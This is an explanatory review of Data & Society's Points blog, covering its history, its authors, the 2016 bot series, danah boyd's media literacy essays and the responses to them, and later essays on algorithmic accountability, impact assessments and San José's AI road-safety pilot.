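# Points, the blog of the research institute Data &amp; Society

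## What Points publishes, who writes it and where it appears

Points is the blog of Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York that studies the social effects of data, automation and AI and aims to improve public understanding of them. The researcher danah boyd, who writes the name in lower case, founded the institute. It opened in 2014 with a borrowed meeting room and twelve fellows, who are researchers, artists or practitioners with temporary positions. By 2020 it had a team of 50, according to its report on June 2018 to December 2019. It is funded entirely by charitable gifts, including from the Ford, MacArthur and Knight foundations, and has a policy of turning down money that would compromise its independence. The institute's stated goal in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) is to shift power away from the tech industry and toward communities, so essays on Points are likely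 to take a position.

The institute's research reports are its most substantial publications, and a blog post usually rests on much less research. Julia Ticona, a postdoctoral scholar there, wrote both. In November 2016 Ticona wrote a Points post responding to a study of gig work by the Pew Research Center, a survey organisation. Ticona later co-wrote *Beyond Disruption*, a report that drew on interviews with over 100 domestic and ride-hailing workers in large US cities, according to Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018*. Some posts come out while a study is still running. Briana Vecchione's August 2025 post on people who turn to chatbots for therapy came from research that the institute described as in progress. It's best to treat such a post as an early look at a project and to check whether a report followed.

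### What the blog was for

Data & Society's *A.P.B* (2016), an early round-up from June of that year, describes Points as "an experimental collection of pieces from the Data & Society community". It published occasional extracts, essays and provocations meant to "complicate, and re-frame" the relations between data, technology and society. The editors had gathered ten new pieces since February and saw clusters forming around control of the public sphere, student data, and the ethics of research and software development.

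By the 2018–2019 report, Data & Society no longer described *Points* as "experimental" or mentioned provocations. It described the blog as a collection of "curated content", still from the institute's wider community. The description on the recent front page is calmer still: "A home for ideas and reflections at the intersection of technology and society", with posts related to "our work and the field". The new wording fits how the blog has changed, from collecting whatever an interesting group of people had to offer to mostly presenting the work of the institute's own research programs.

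### How an early series came together

In December 2015 the institute tried out a "provocateur in residence" format, in which it would invite one person for a week to lead its staff and friends through a topic, using any suitable mix of seminars, field trips and hackathons, if enough of them wanted that guest. The first was Sam Woolley, who researched political bots, programs that post on services such as Twitter or talk with people there. In *How To Think About Bots (New York)*, Gorwa (2015) described the group Woolley assembled as scholars, activists, artists and policy thinkers. Two months later, in *Talking bots* (2016), Data & Society announced "bot week" on Points, with nine pieces and a list of the participants and the bots they had cited.

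The opening essay had thirteen authors, including Woolley and boyd. Motherboard, a technology news site, ran it first, on 23 February 2016. The Oxford Internet Institute reposted it five days later as *Botifesto* (Woolley, boyd and colleagues, 2016). *How to Think About Bots*, the Data & Society copy, centers on the idea that bots are semi-autonomous. Part of what a bot does comes from its programmer's intentions and part from algorithms reacting to input from the internet, so blame is hard to assign. Its best example is the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on random purchases from an online black market. It bought MDMA pills, and Swiss police seized the laptop. The artists said they took responsibility, but the prosecutor dropped the charges because of the public interest in the questions the work raised.

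The thirteen authors opposed a blanket ban on bots, since it would also remove those that help journalists. They offered two values as starting points for rules: decisional privacy, which is the freedom to make important choices, such as how to vote, without interference, and a public debate with many voices. They conceded that decisional privacy doesn't settle much by itself, because a bot that nudges people toward healthier habits also interferes with their choices.

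Other contributors wrote from their own practice. The organisers asked the poet Allison Parrish for a provocation, and Parrish responded with *Bots*, which defined bots as procedural, uncreative, data-driven and a kind of graffiti, then argued that each of these traits can silence people as easily as it can criticise the powerful. Lloyd (2016), in *Our friends, the bots?*, described a bot that remixed the chat history of a group of acquaintances and interrupted their conversation at least once every 15 messages. The members argued over whether it was more like a pet, a parrot or something with no good name. This material is thoughtful but provides little evidence. It covers one chat group, a handful of art projects and some legal anecdotes, with no attempt to measure how many bots there were or what they changed.

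A shorter version of Lloyd's essay had already run on the blog of the New York Times R&D Lab. So at least two of the nine pieces had appeared elsewhere first in some form, and Points served to collect a workshop's output as much as to publish it for the first time.

### Where the posts are now

Points began on Medium, a blog-hosting service. Links to Points posts in Data & Society's *Annual Report 2023* (2025) still led there, while those in the report on 2025 lead to the institute's own site. The full list of posts on Data & Society's *Points* refers readers to the Medium archive for additional posts from before March 2024, though the institute's site also lists many older posts, back to 2015.

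By mid-2026 the institute had rebuilt that site. The new menu lists the blog under "News and Events" and has a separate "Research and Resource Library" under "Our Work". *How to Think About Bots* is now in the library, so someone looking for an old essay can search for its title there first, then on Medium, and, if neither has it, try the outlet that first published it.

The list on the institute's site is incomplete, so it can't replace the archive. In June 2016 the editors counted ten new pieces since bot week, but the list has only four entries for March to June 2016. For February 2016, it includes only Parrish's and Lloyd's contributions to the bot series. Many entries also lack descriptions, including four of the ten from August to December 2024.

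The details need checking too. The institute's review of 2024, Data & Society (2024), is dated 19 December 2025. On the blog's front page, "All the Lonely People", an essay about chatbots and loneliness, appears with the summary of a different post. The bots essay has thirteen authors, but the page for Data & Society's *Samuel Woolley* credits eight of them. None of this is serious, but it can lead to a wrong citation.

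### Kinds of post and how the institute sorts them

A typical Points post is a short essay that makes an argument. In January 2017, for instance, Data & Society published essays by Alice Marwick on why the tech industry's commitment to free speech falls short when organised groups harass people, and by Caroline Jack on the loose use of the word "propaganda".

Posts adapted from talks were nearly as common in the early years. In November 2016, Points published remarks that boyd had prepared for a roundtable at the European Parliament, and a talk to a US Commerce Department advisory council followed in April 2017. The best known of boyd's talks on the blog is about media literacy and belongs with the essays on platforms, the online services that host and rank what their users post.

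Field notes have become more frequent. One team wrote up a research road trip through Pennsylvania in February 2025, and Anuli Akanegbu reported in January 2026 on a visit to a cybersecurity training program. Points also publishes miscellaneous pieces, including Emanuel Moss's reading list on ethical tech, boyd's recommendation of a book about automated welfare systems, and a clinical social worker's account of why technology has barely changed the job. Some posts are institutional news, such as year-end reviews or the announcement of a three-year strategy.

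Points has kept publishing curated series through every change of host. In April 2025 Data & Society ran "The Cloud is Dead", a series on the communities and environments behind computing, and in June it ran one on technology and democracy with the magazine Tech Policy Press. In November Emnet Tafesse and Abigail Oppong began a series by researchers across Africa, Asia, South America and the Caribbean on whether AI reinforces or reshapes power imbalances.

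Early posts have no subject heading beyond "Points". The current headings, "Policy and Accountability", "Participation and Trust" and "Reframing Our Relationship to Technology", first appear on posts from spring 2023. A newer heading, "AI in Science", is a single series by one researcher, Ranjit Singh. The headings are a poor guide to subject. An essay on a Google data center in Oregon appears under "Reframing", one on Virginia's data centers under "Policy and Accountability", and one on reopening the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to power AI under "Participation and Trust".

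### Who writes

Between June 2016 and May 2019, boyd wrote at least ten of the thirty posts on the institute's list, seven of them adapted from talks. The postdoctoral scholars Jack, Ticona and Francesca Tripodi also wrote in these years, as did the researcher Robyn Caplan. Data & Society's list for April 2019 includes a post by Mutale Nkonde, then a fellow, on technologists who work in the public interest. Outsiders with loose ties to the institute also contributed, such as Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research, who was one of its advisers and wrote about YouTube in January 2018.

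The later regular contributors are mostly staff. Janet Haven, who became executive director in 2017–2018, writes on strategy and federal policy. A 2023 post was an extract from a dissent Haven led as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher, writes about accountability, including algorithmic impact assessments (structured studies of whom an automated system affects and how). Singh directs the AI on the Ground program and Tamara Kneese the climate program. Researchers Livia Garofalo and Vecchione have studied how people use chatbots for emotional support, and Akanegbu researches labor. By 2023 boyd was no longer on the institute's board.

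Affiliates, who belong to the institute's network but not its permanent staff, still write for the series, as do people from other organisations. For example, Nicholas E. Stewart of the Justice Education Project wrote about official accounts releasing manipulated images of arrests.

### How much it publishes, and on what

The four most recent pages of the list hold 40 posts from January 2025 to May 2026, or about 2.4 a month. They are unevenly spaced. Of the 25 posts from 2025, six came in April, including "The Cloud is Dead", and five in December, while March, May and July had none. The 40 posts include introductory pages for series, so the number of essays is a little lower. Many old posts are missing from the list, so comparing this rate with that of the early years would be unreliable.

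Nineteen of the 40 posts come under the rubric "Reframing Our Relationship to Technology" and nine under "Policy and Accountability". "Participation and Trust" and "AI in Science" have four each, and the other four posts have another label or none. The rubrics cut across subjects, so the table sorts the 30 posts from January 2025 to early February 2026 by main subject. A few could have gone in another row.

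| Main subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Data centers, energy, mining and electronics factories, and the places around them | 11 |
| Work and job training | 4 |
| Chatbots as therapists or companions | 3 |
| AI and power in poorer countries and small island states | 3 |
| AI in scientific research | 2 |
| Content moderation on platforms | 1 |
| Other: democracy, tech policy, racism in data, an impact assessment, the institute's own plans and review | 6 |

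More than a third of the posts are about the physical side of AI. Platforms were the blog's main concern in 2016 and 2017, but only one essay, on content moderation and genocide, is now about them. Nearly all the material in the three chatbot posts comes from one research project.

The readership of Points is unknown. A search turns up no Medium follower count or page views for the blog, and the institute's annual reports for 2017–2018, 2018–2019, 2023 and 2025 give no readership figure. The institute does publish some numbers for its events. Over 850 guests came to its talks and in-house events between May 2017 and May 2018, and over 650 people registered for a 2023 online panel on President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute clearly values the blog, since its report on 2025 links to ten Points posts.

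## Essays on platforms, fake news and media literacy, 2016 to 2018

The early essays on platforms began with a dispute over Trending, a box on Facebook that listed popular news topics. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported that a team of anonymous journalists curated it, and one of them said the team routinely removed certain right-wing political sites. Ingram (2016), in *Data Sheet*, described how this set off a national discussion about bias and the power of social platforms.

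On Points, boyd responded with "Facebook Must Be Accountable to the Public". In the closing lines, which Casilli (2016) shared online on 14 May, boyd wrote that Facebook can use its power for good or evil, so society needs checks and balances whatever the company's intentions. On this view, it hardly matters whether the Trending team was biased. Caplan and boyd (2016) opened a primer from the same week, *Who Controls the Public Sphere in an Era of Algorithms?*, by asking whether Facebook could determine the outcome of that year's election. They pointed to Facebook's own experiments, in which messages about voting and an "I Voted" button made users slightly more likely to vote.

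### The January 2017 essays

By January 2017 Donald Trump had won the election and the debate had shifted to "fake news". Points published six essays together on 5 January. Boing Boing ran boyd's introduction to them the next day in *Six essays on media, technology and politics from Data & Society* (2017). In it, boyd wrote that the group believed it was watching "a systematic attack on democracy, equality, and freedom" and that there was no simple solution.

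Three of the six essays were by boyd. "Why America is Self-Segregating" described structural changes over twenty years that had deepened polarisation. "Hacking the Attention Economy" argued that online trolling had grown from a game into coordinated, political manipulation of the news media. Companies struggle to stop this manipulation, the essay said, partly because it takes so many forms, from harassment to coded phrases that only insiders understand. *Links for 2017-01-07* (2017), a post on the blog jmason.ie, quoted the essay's line that journalists were being "played like a fiddle". boyd's remaining essay, "Did Media Literacy Backfire?", drew the most attention.

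Jack (2017), in *What's Propaganda Got To Do With It?*, argued that calling news "propaganda" expresses a real suspicion of powerful media but brings to mind a scheming state, which draws attention away from everyone else who can now influence the news. Jack's main example was Pizzagate, a false story that Hillary Clinton's circle ran a child abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. Users of Reddit and 4chan, some of whom may have been joking, built the story from leaked emails. It led a man to fire a rifle inside the restaurant.

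*How do you deal with a problem like fake news?* (Caplan, 2017) is the most practical of the six. Facebook had just announced that it would fight fake news with user reports, software, outside fact-checkers and limits on advertising, and Caplan found a weakness in each measure. Users are poor judges of fake news. In a Pew survey, about two thirds felt confident of spotting it, while a quarter admitted to having shared some. The software would reportedly treat a story that people read but didn't share as suspect, which would count against dry investigative reporting. Facebook wasn't going to pay the fact-checkers. The company would still make money from whatever people shared most, so Caplan saw little hope of changing what publishers produce until that business model changed.

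Marwick (2017), in *Are There Limits to Online Free Speech?*, argued that technologists who put free speech above every other value help white nationalists. The best part compares organised harassment with spam. In 1994 a law firm advertised its services to 6,000 discussion groups on Usenet, an early network of online forums. Users retaliated, and engineers later built filters. According to Marwick, nobody defended the spammers' right to speak. People saw that spam would ruin the forums for everyone else. Marwick thinks organised harassment does the same, because it frightens people, especially women of color, into silence.

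The comparison is limited because people agree much more readily on what counts as spam than on what counts as hate speech. Marwick also places Section 230, the US rule that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, when it is part of the Communications Decency Act. The error doesn't affect the argument, but a reader citing the essay could repeat it.

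The institute followed several of these essays with longer work. *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (2017) described how far-right groups use "attention hacking" to make their ideas more visible. Jack's *Lexicon of Lies* turned the interest in loose vocabulary into a guide with teaching materials. *Dead Reckoning* (Caplan, Hanson and Donovan, 2018) examined content moderation after "fake news".

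### "Did Media Literacy Backfire?"

After the election, many progressives called for more media literacy education, which teaches people to analyse, judge and make media. Although boyd had supported such teaching for over a decade, she now argued that more of it would probably fail because it ignores the culture in which people take in information.

The essay starts with a teenage girl in the Midwest who told boyd that nobody can get pregnant before 16 and that kissing spreads AIDS. She and her friends had "done the research" by finding websites that supported their beliefs, and she hadn't asked a doctor. Many students boyd met had heard at school that Wikipedia was untrustworthy and that they should look things up for themselves. They had concluded that they should believe whatever Google showed first.

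According to the essay, teachers tell students to ask who published a claim and what biases the author might have. That works if everyone already agrees that the *New York Times*, scientific journals and people with advanced degrees deserve trust. But some families despise the "liberal media", some see science as an attack on their religion, and some regard degrees as a weapon of the elite. A student from such a family can follow the instructions faithfully and still reject the sources the teacher had in mind. Advice to "follow the money" can also lead a student to antisemitic conclusions, when someone hands them a list of powerful media figures with Jewish names.

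Another factor for boyd is personal responsibility. Americans learn to manage their own pensions and health insurance, and likewise to work out the truth for themselves. When people who do this also distrust the press, they take a debunking as a sign that there must be something to the story, because reporters are working so hard to deny it. This is how boyd explains Pizzagate, which most people first heard about from news outlets that were refuting it. The man with the rifle had gone to find out the truth for himself. Similarly, parents who refuse vaccines set their own experience against that of experts, and the more dismissively the experts replied, the more sympathy the parents won.

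Fact-check labels wouldn't help much either, in boyd's view, because believers would ignore them. Instead, boyd saw a need for a cultural change in whom people trust, but admitted to having no plan for it and called the path forward "hazy."

The core of this argument is plausible, since a rule such as "check the source" leads people with different ideas about sources to different results. But the title blames media literacy, while most of the essay is about something wider. When boyd writes that the gunman did what "we've taught people to do", "we" includes the self-esteem movement, modern parenting and the American ideal of self-reliance. The essay gives no evidence that the gunman, or the parents who refuse vaccines, were ever taught media literacy. In its summary, Boing Boing more cautiously wrote that such teaching "may have contributed" to distrust.

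### The 2018 keynote

In March 2018 boyd developed the argument in "What Hath We Wrought?", a keynote at SXSW EDU, an education conference in Texas. Points published the text as "You Think You Want Media Literacy… Do You?". The 2017 essay had been about whom people trust. boyd now argued that people also differ in epistemology, that is, in how they decide what counts as knowledge. Some rely on evidence that independent experts have checked, others on scripture or experience. All of them believe they are thinking critically, so boyd warned that media literacy could become "an assertion of authority over epistemology", with teachers declaring only one way of knowing legitimate.

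The strongest support for this comes from the sociologist Francesca Tripodi, who in 2017 studied how conservative communities made sense of President Trump's contradictory statements. People kept mentioning "The Word" when they discussed the speeches, so Tripodi accompanied them to Bible study. There they read texts closely for the meaning behind the literal words, and they read the speeches in the same way. Opponents who point out Trump's inaccuracies therefore miss what these listeners think they heard. The finding is useful because it shows that people with plenty of interpretive skill can reach conclusions that most media literacy teachers would not. But they learned the skill at church, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of school lessons. Tripodi kept working on the subject, and the CV of Marwick (2024) lists a 2023 article by Tripodi, Marwick and Garcia called "Do Your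 Own Research", on the spread of disinformation.

Another example came from adverts for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, whose motto was "question more". In one advert, RT asked how reliable the evidence for human influence on the climate was. In another, it asked whether only terrorists commit terror, a question many left-wing activists would welcome. Both adverts ended with the claim that the more you question, the more you know. According to boyd, the US and UK banned the adverts, RT advertised the bans, and the press coverage made RT look like a brave outlet punished for asking questions. The example works well because a teacher could use most of the adverts' wording in a classroom. But boyd gives no evidence on whether people trained to question sources were more likely to fall for RT.

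According to boyd, the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 had looked up the killing of Trayvon Martin on Wikipedia and come across the phrase "black on white crime". He typed it into Google and landed on a racist website that began his radicalisation. Extremists prepare for such searches. They promote a phrase such as "crisis actors", which falsely implies that survivors of school shootings are performers, until journalists feel obliged to refute it and some of their audience searches for it.

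Teaching students to make media is no safeguard, boyd added, since neo-Nazis are very good at making media.

At the conference, boyd said "I am lost" about what teachers should do instead, according to Wan (2018) in *danah boyd*, a report for the education news site EdSurge. The written version still offers some ideas, which boyd calls an educated guess. Teachers could ask why people with different worldviews read the same item differently, and have students learn to explain an opposing view while keeping their own. They could teach confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever fits existing beliefs. They could show the "gorilla experiment", in which viewers counting basketball passes often fail to notice a gorilla. Students could also compare fan fiction that fills the gaps in a story in different ways, to see how readily the mind supplies what is missing. For toxic material, boyd suggests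 taking things out of context to keep some emotional distance, for example by reading a transcript without the video.

All these exercises direct students' attention to their own faults rather than the media's. They sound sensible, but boyd has little evidence either that they work or that the old lessons failed. Still, boyd deserves credit for admitting that people who know they are being manipulated may still be unable to resist, and that this is where the proposal "starts to get shaky".

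### What the research on teaching supports

The institute had published a more systematic assessment two weeks before the keynote. In *The Promises, Challenges, and Futures of Media Literacy*, Bulger and Davison (2018) surveyed existing programs and research and found benefits in three areas: responding to breaking news, connecting critical thinking with changes in behavior, and evaluating partisan content. One study they cite covered 283 students at 38 high schools who made news reports with local public television stations. By their own ratings, the students had more intellectual curiosity and became better at comparing fact and opinion.

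Bulger and Davison also found that some teaching has little or no effect with certain materials, and that it can make people overconfident. Overconfident students trust their own judgment too much and might be fooled by any source, whereas boyd worried that lessons push distrustful students further from reliable sources. The girl who had "done the research" fits the description of an overconfident student at least as well as that of a distrustful one. The report therefore gives boyd partial support, which isn't fully independent because boyd thanks Bulger for feedback on both essays.

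They complained mainly that nobody had good enough data. They called for a national evidence base and for lessons that cover what people do online as well as how they interpret things. They also objected that most training makes the individual responsible for problems that platforms and institutions help create, a point on which they and boyd plainly agree.

A 2019 review of media literacy as a remedy for "Truth Decay", the shrinking role of facts in public life, ran into a similar problem. Studies define and measure outcomes so differently that their findings are hard to combine, according to the abstract posted by Education Research Report (2019). The Canadian organisation MediaSmarts accepts that lessons can backfire, but in its *Can Media Literacy Backfire?* the most common form is more mundane than the one boyd describes. Students resist the subject and insist that an advert is "just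 an ad", especially if they first meet media education as teenagers.

Formal media literacy teaching may also reach too few people to explain much of a whole country's distrust. *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, cites a 2021 survey of 11 countries in which only 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received training in using online tools against misinformation, and a 2020 report that found provision in US schools uneven and insufficient. The crude advice that boyd heard in classrooms, such as avoiding Wikipedia and using Google, may have reached far more people, but surveys of training wouldn't measure that.

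Researchers could test the claim by giving the same lessons to students who trust the news and students who don't, keeping a comparison group that gets no lessons, and measuring trust in reliable and unreliable outlets separately. An average improvement across a class wouldn't settle the question, because it could hide harm to the distrustful students.

### The educators' replies

Media literacy teachers mostly felt that boyd had described something they don't do. Faith Rogow, one of several people Blogwalker quotes, wrote that the field teaches people to routinely "interrogate" everything they see, not to doubt it. Renee Hobbs, who directs the Media Education Lab at the University of Rhode Island, pointed to the range of classroom work, from film analysis and memes to public service announcements, that lets students discuss their choices as makers and consumers of media. Rogers (2018), a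 high school journalism teacher, wrote in *Teaching Media Literacy With A Cape After SXSWEdu* that boyd's speech was unsettling but strengthened Rogers's belief in simple lessons about seeking and reporting the truth.

These replies don't fully answer boyd's argument. In the keynote, boyd had already conceded that the ideal version of media literacy barely exists in schools, and criticised a "perverted version" in which students compare CNN with Fox. Good practice in some classrooms doesn't show that the bad version is rare. But boyd's evidence that it's common is a decade of visiting schools, and teachers have experience too. In *The powers of digital literacies*, Alexander drew on twenty years of work with hundreds of campuses. Alexander recognised the hostility to Wikipedia, but had also seen many university programs that teach students to find and weigh sources without the CNN-versus-Fox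 exercise.

Noula, an education researcher at the London School of Economics, made the most damaging criticism, which is that boyd never defines critical thinking. Noula thinks boyd treats it as little more than doubt. In critical pedagogy, the tradition Noula works in, critical thinking includes examining one's own social position and biases, which is close to what boyd recommends as an alternative. Noula's criticism seems right, and it means the dispute is partly about the definition of critical thinking. boyd nearly admits this by saying that the proposed exercises could also be called media literacy.

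On 16 March boyd added a link to a published reply to critics. "I am not arguing that media literacy causes hatred," boyd wrote in the reply, in a passage Alexander quotes. boyd's claim was that media literacy doesn't solve hatred, and that well-meant interventions can do harm when they don't work. This is easier to defend than the claim in the keynote, where boyd was "fairly certain" that crude forms of critical thinking had already backfired. The education writer Downes thought the reply was good but wanted more about power.

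In the answer, boyd also asked the critics whether they could name programs rooted in conservative and religious communities, whether white evangelical, Black or Latino. Alexander, who agreed that teaching across political lines can easily backfire, couldn't name one in the United States. But Alexander and Noula both rejected boyd's remark that the real remedies, dismantling "financialized capitalism" and reconnecting people across society, aren't recommendations for educators. Both think education has a part in social change.

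### How the essays spread

A librarians' blog, Information Literacy (2017), discussed the 2017 essay within two weeks, and the Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake reprinted it in full. According to the record of Boyd (2017), *Did media literacy backfire?*, a version also appeared in the *Journal of Applied Youth Studies*, with an abstract that nearly repeats the opening of the Points post. The Open University's copy, Boyd (2017), *Has media literacy become self-destructive?*, stops just before the discussion of Pizzagate, so it omits the passages on vaccines and labels and boyd's admission of having "missed the mark". VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, republished Marwick's *Are There Limits to Online Free Speech?* in two parts.

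EdSurge and K-12 Dive covered the keynote, and Center for Media & Social Impact's *Platform Anxiety at SXSW* called it "blistering". *DigiURI Media Club* (2019), from Hobbs's Media Education Lab, set the speech for discussion and listed replies to read alongside it. *Media education and the limits of literacy*, a journal article, uses boyd as its example of someone who doubts that media literacy suits a "post-truth" age. Education Week covered the Bulger and Davison report in 2018 for its caution. NAMLE, the US association of media literacy educators, still cited the report in its 2024 review, *Making the Case*, to support teaching people to assess credibility and bias.

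Cynthia Davidson showed a class at Stony Brook University video excerpts of the keynote that accompanied an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. After a student wrote up the whole talk in *Danah Boyd on Media Literacy* (2018), Davidson commented that the *Chronicle* article had done some cherry-picking, and that seeing snips of the video had a different effect from seeing all of it.

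## Essays on holding algorithms and AI companies to account

Many people who worried about automated decisions wanted companies to publish their algorithms, the instructions that a computer follows. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, boyd (2016) argued that this "creates false hope", since outsiders can read all of a system's code and still be unable to make anyone answer for its effects. Points published the essay on 29 November 2016, five weeks before the essay on media literacy and three weeks after boyd had made the argument by video at a roundtable in the European Parliament.

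### Why publishing an algorithm isn't enough

The essay's first example is Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, free software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. Anyone could read the code, everyone agreed on what it should do, and many businesses had good reason to want it secure. It still took two and a half years for anyone to find the flaw. The example is weaker than it looks because, although thousands of programmers used OpenSSL, only a handful maintained it, and programmers can use code without checking it. Someone at Google eventually found the flaw by reviewing the public code.

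boyd's second point is that an algorithm reveals little without its data. Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts that each user sees, works by comparing one user's clicks and likes with everyone else's. An outsider with only the code couldn't tell why a particular post appeared, and handing over the data would violate users' privacy.

The main objection is that nobody has settled what these systems should aim for. Fairness could mean giving everyone the same opportunity or correcting existing inequality, and until people choose, they can't say whether a published system has failed. Programmers build what their clients ask for. Retailers wanted scheduling software that spread labor as efficiently as possible, and their workers got irregular hours and double shifts without sleep. The software worked as intended, so boyd blamed the goal and how retailers used the software, and asked who had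 the power to change it.

A dispute from earlier that year shows how hard the choice can be. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Both can be true, as these invented numbers show:

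| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| People the software flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, and the software flags 60% of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 40% of the non-reoffenders in group A and only 10% in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, software that makes mistakes can't make all three figures the same for both groups. Someone has to decide which figure matters most, and reading the code won't help them decide.

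Engineers can do more when the law has already settled the question. boyd praised computer scientists who adjusted the training data for hiring software so that the software couldn't infer an applicant's race or gender from other details. They took their definition of fairness from US employment law. In a later paper, boyd and four colleagues were more cautious. They warned that mathematical definitions can oversimplify fairness and that a new tool may change its setting in ways its designers didn't intend, according to the summary in Data & Society's 2024 reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*.

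The case for transparency is still good, and COMPAS supports it. ProPublica could check the scores because a Florida county released them under the state's public records law. It needed only the scores and a record of who had gone on to reoffend, not the code.

Other speakers at the roundtable wanted similarly practical kinds of disclosure, according to an attendee from UnBias, a British research project on fairness in algorithms. Joris van Hoboken, a legal scholar, wanted to know what systems optimise for. Yann Bonnet of the French Digital Council wanted platforms to give businesses notice before changing how they work. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft warned that transparency can also help people manipulate a system. boyd's argument works well against expecting published code to lead to accountability, but it's much weaker against publishing goals and results, because workers can't challenge a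 scheduling goal they don't know about.

### Asking the people affected

An algorithmic impact assessment should begin before anyone uses the system. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a version for public agencies that is similar to an environmental impact assessment.

Such an assessment can find only the harms that somebody thinks to look for. Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, the February 2023 post that introduced a series on Points, argued that people had too few words for what AI does to them. It said that "surveillance, bias, and opacity" had become the usual list, and that most attention went to problems for which developers could easily find a technical fix.

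The series grew out of an online workshop in March 2022, where participants discussed fifteen unfinished papers. They looked at harms in medicine, child protective services and the natural environment, according to Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms Workshop*. Jutta Haider's essay in the series connected algorithmic harm with climate change. A longer list of harms is useful, but it also makes an assessment harder to finish. An agency can count a tool's errors for different groups fairly easily, but measuring the tool's contribution to climate change is much harder.

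In May 2023 the institute set up the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab to try out assessments in real organisations. By September 2024 the lab's staff had come to prefer the term "impact engagement", as they explained in Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024). The work depended on building long-term relationships, and they thought communities should stay involved beyond one or two workshops. In one city, residents wanted to learn about AI themselves, not just evaluate a system for the city.

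The post is most convincing on practical obstacles. One product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop. Elsewhere, staff working with the lab lost their jobs or had to rush because their contracts were ending. The team also worried about rubber-stamping harmful systems, since it often had no final say over them. But some partners told the team that its presence allowed them to say no or slow down.

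A drawback of the new name is that an organisation can engage with people for months without committing itself to anything, whereas an assessment ends with a finding that a regulator could demand to see.

### The San José pilot

One of the lab's first three pilots was in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove around one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping. They also trained it to recognise tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

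The city's privacy office was already working with the lab to gather the views of community organisations when *The Guardian* reported on the pilot in 2024. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes the public response as "swift and fierce". Residents had already raised many of the same concerns with the lab. They feared the city would use the software to penalise people instead of helping them find housing, and they questioned whether the city was doing enough about rising rents.

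But the residents who spoke to the lab were mainly people working for immigrant rights. The city itself had contacted organisations that represent homeless people, so it's unclear how much say the people in the tents and vehicles had.

After the article, the city shifted its focus from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety, which residents had also named as a priority. Young and Kneese think the newspaper was better than the assessment at getting the city to act. Assessments rarely include any way to make an organisation act, and organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented concerns.

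The city's accounts make this less clear. The city dropped encampment detection because of limited capacity and privacy concerns, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's status report. It did test the detection of lived-in vehicles, which was only 12.5% accurate, compared with 97% for potholes. The lab's conversations with residents could not have produced the 12.5% figure, so this kind of assessment also needs technical tests.

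In September 2025, a month before the Points post, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the city's AI was "trained to spot". Staff may have reused an old description, but Young and Kneese's account suggests a more complete retreat than the city's does. The city's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* forbids using the footage to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, but lets police request stored footage.

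In the pilot's second phase, the city held two public webinars and ran a survey. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a nonprofit that supports the project, said early respondents were comfortable with the AI only if humans oversaw it. But a caption in the same article describes a future system in which no human needs to verify what the AI "sees". The city has since reported that the system flagged nearly 70% of issues before residents did, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*.

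Young and Kneese want future assessors to report directly to senior decision-makers, to treat a slower timeline as valuable in itself, to work in public and to find allies such as journalists. They admit that working with the press may conflict with the close partnership that assessors often need to see a system at all.

The lab's 2025 toolkit reflects only some of this. It provides scripts, slides and consent forms for two sessions with each community group, one introducing AI and one discussing the system. On its project page, *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, the lab recommends publishing the finished assessment. Data & Society's starter guide recommends consulting people as early as possible and leaving "ample time" to prepare. It also lists a "PR emergency" among the occasions for using the toolkit. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) changed that phrase to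 "crisis response".

Neither guide includes advice on getting findings to senior officials or the press, although outside pressure had mattered most in San José. The omission is understandable because both guides are mainly for city employees, and the institute made the 2026 edition with the GovAI Coalition, in which San José has a leading role.

### The reply to the pause letter

The institute has been much less willing to work through the companies that build the most powerful AI models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Haven and Jenna Burrell, then the institute's director of research, replied on Points on 3 April with *AI Harms Are Already Here*.

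In three paragraphs, Haven and Burrell argue that AI is already harming people, so rules can't wait for more powerful models. They say the industry shouldn't decide what is acceptable, because a handful of companies would then set the direction of AI for everyone. They want government to regulate instead, starting from people's rights, and suggest building on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles the White House published in October 2022. For the harms, they rely mostly on a link to a statement by DAIR, another research institute, which is a weakness in an essay with that title.

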